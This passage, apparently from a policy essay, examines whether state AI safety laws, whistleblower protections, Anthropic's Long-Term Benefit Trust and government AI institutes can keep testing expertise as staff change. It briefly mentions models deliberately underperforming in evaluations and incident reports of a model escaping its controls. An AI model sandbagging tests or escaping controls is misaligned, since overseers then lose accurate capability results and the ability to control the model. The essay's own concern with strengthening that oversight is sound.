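A common objection to rules like these is that they preserve paperwork but not the competence or candour that made it useful. The objection is a strong one. NASA required its managers to use a database of lessons, and they rarely did. Formal compliance can become decoupled from practice, so a company could meet every state deadline with a testing team that no longer understood its own tests.

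The state laws even give companies an incentive to forget. They forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its new model is well below the level of dangerous biological knowledge, but the grader used to test it rejects correct answers. If staff know about the fault, the company may be breaking the law. If the only person who knew has left, the statement could be an honest mistake. A court might still find it unreasonable to lose such an important fact, but the law does not clearly require the company to keep it.

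Penalties can also make companies less candid. It is much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to run a test on 100 questions with a threshold of 40 than a promise to run "appropriate evaluations". The legal duty to follow a framework therefore gives lawyers a reason to remove the details that a successor would need. The requirement to justify material changes works against this, but only for details that were in the framework at the start.

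The case for outside duties is that they let a new employee insist on safety work without first earning colleagues' trust. Dave, the ethics worker, had to rely on persuasion, but a successor who can cite a legal duty, such as a deadline for publishing results, can raise an objection that colleagues have to deal with, even if the successor is new, unpopular and bad at office politics.

California also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Companies must tell new employees in these roles about their rights. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois has similar protections but does not state this rule of proof. New York's act adds no protections for employees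 who make such reports.

These protections would not cover everything that testers need to say. They apply to reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI was about communicating with METR, so this part of California's law might not have helped him even if his account is entirely correct. An employee also needs reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger or a violation, so the testers who thought GPT-4o was slightly off would probably not have qualified.

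An employee's standing also depends on what happens if the company ignores them. The American penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%, whereas the maximum penalty under the EU's AI Act would be 3%, or $300 million. A manager might be tempted to accept the American penalty in order to release on time, although the company would also risk bad publicity.

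On balance, the reply is convincing about authority, because a law can give a successor the right to demand a test, but it is weak on knowledge, because somebody still has to teach them what a score of 45 means. The objection would be much weaker if auditors examined people as well as files. They could ask the new head of testing to explain why each threshold was chosen, then show them ten conversations in which a model deliberately underperforms and count how often they recognise it.

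### Anthropic's trust

A company can also build safety into its own governance. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Fortune reported in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, that the trustees are not allowed to hold company stock directly. They therefore have less personal reason than shareholders to want a quick launch.

The trust is a standing institution, and its continuity was tested early, in April 2024, when Paul Christiano stepped down as a trustee to work for the US government. The remaining trustees could still elect directors, and they appointed one the following month. A testing team that lost one of its few experts might not carry on so smoothly, because running a biology test requires much more specialised knowledge than choosing a director.

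The trust influences daily safety work indirectly. It can choose directors who care about safety, and the board can replace a chief executive who does not. But the trustees do not run tests, approve launches or set the testing budget. If Anthropic's head of testing left and nobody replaced them, the trust could help only if someone told the trustees or the board. The board committee in the White House accord might be more useful in that case, because it would receive reports directly from the internal team and the auditors.

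The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend the arrangement. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This is a sensible precaution against trustees who behave badly, but it also means the trust is safest while the main shareholders support it.

Much of that support now depends on seven people. According to Fortune, a single share held through a company of Anthropic's co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the trust elects. The founders lose this control once the number of them in that company has been below three for 90 days. Five of the seven would have to leave, so the arrangement has a truck factor of five. That is better than most of the software projects in Avelino and colleagues' study, but founders who have worked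 together for years could easily leave for the same reason.

### Do the outside bodies keep their own people?

Outside oversight has the same weakness as the teams it oversees if it depends on a few experts. The two best-known government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both test frontier models. Their governments set them up in 2023 as AI safety institutes, without passing a law. The British institute survived a change of government in 2024. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office, and the administration renamed the institute that June.

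Neither institute appears to publish how many of its technical staff leave each year, so we can't tell how much knowledge either has lost. If one lost 30% of them annually, only about a third of the people who had tested a given model would still be there after three years. Both recruit from the same small pool as the AI companies and presumably cannot match their pay. When someone leaves for a developer, the institute has fewer people who remember what that developer told it before.

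Political support for outside testing can also change quickly. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their supposed ideology, and that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called outside assessments "pseudoscience". By September 2026 Trump had endorsed outside assessments, and some of the evaluators had met with the American center. An expert deciding whether to spend five years at the center might reasonably wonder how long the endorsement will last.

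The bodies that enforce the state laws are more secure but have less experience with AI. In California and Illinois, incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency, and New York has put its new office in the department that regulates banks and insurers. New York and Illinois will charge the large developers for this work. The agencies set the charges, so a developer cannot cut an agency's budget in response to an unwelcome question, as NASA's programmes could.

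Federal law could still replace much of this state law. California's act does not apply where federal law overrides it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework, and at about the same time two members of Congress from different parties released a draft bill (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Illinois will let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own law, but only if that standard also requires independent audits of at least similar strength. A weaker federal standard therefore could not replace the Illinois audit unless Congress overrode the state law altogether.

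The states will also build a small public record of incidents. California must publish its first yearly summary of critical incidents by January 1, 2027, New York a year later and Illinois the year after that. The summaries will combine incidents and leave out companies' names, so a tester at another developer may learn that a model escaped its controls without learning how. If the agencies want to retain the lessons when their own staff leave, they will need to keep the full reports organised and have more than one official read them.
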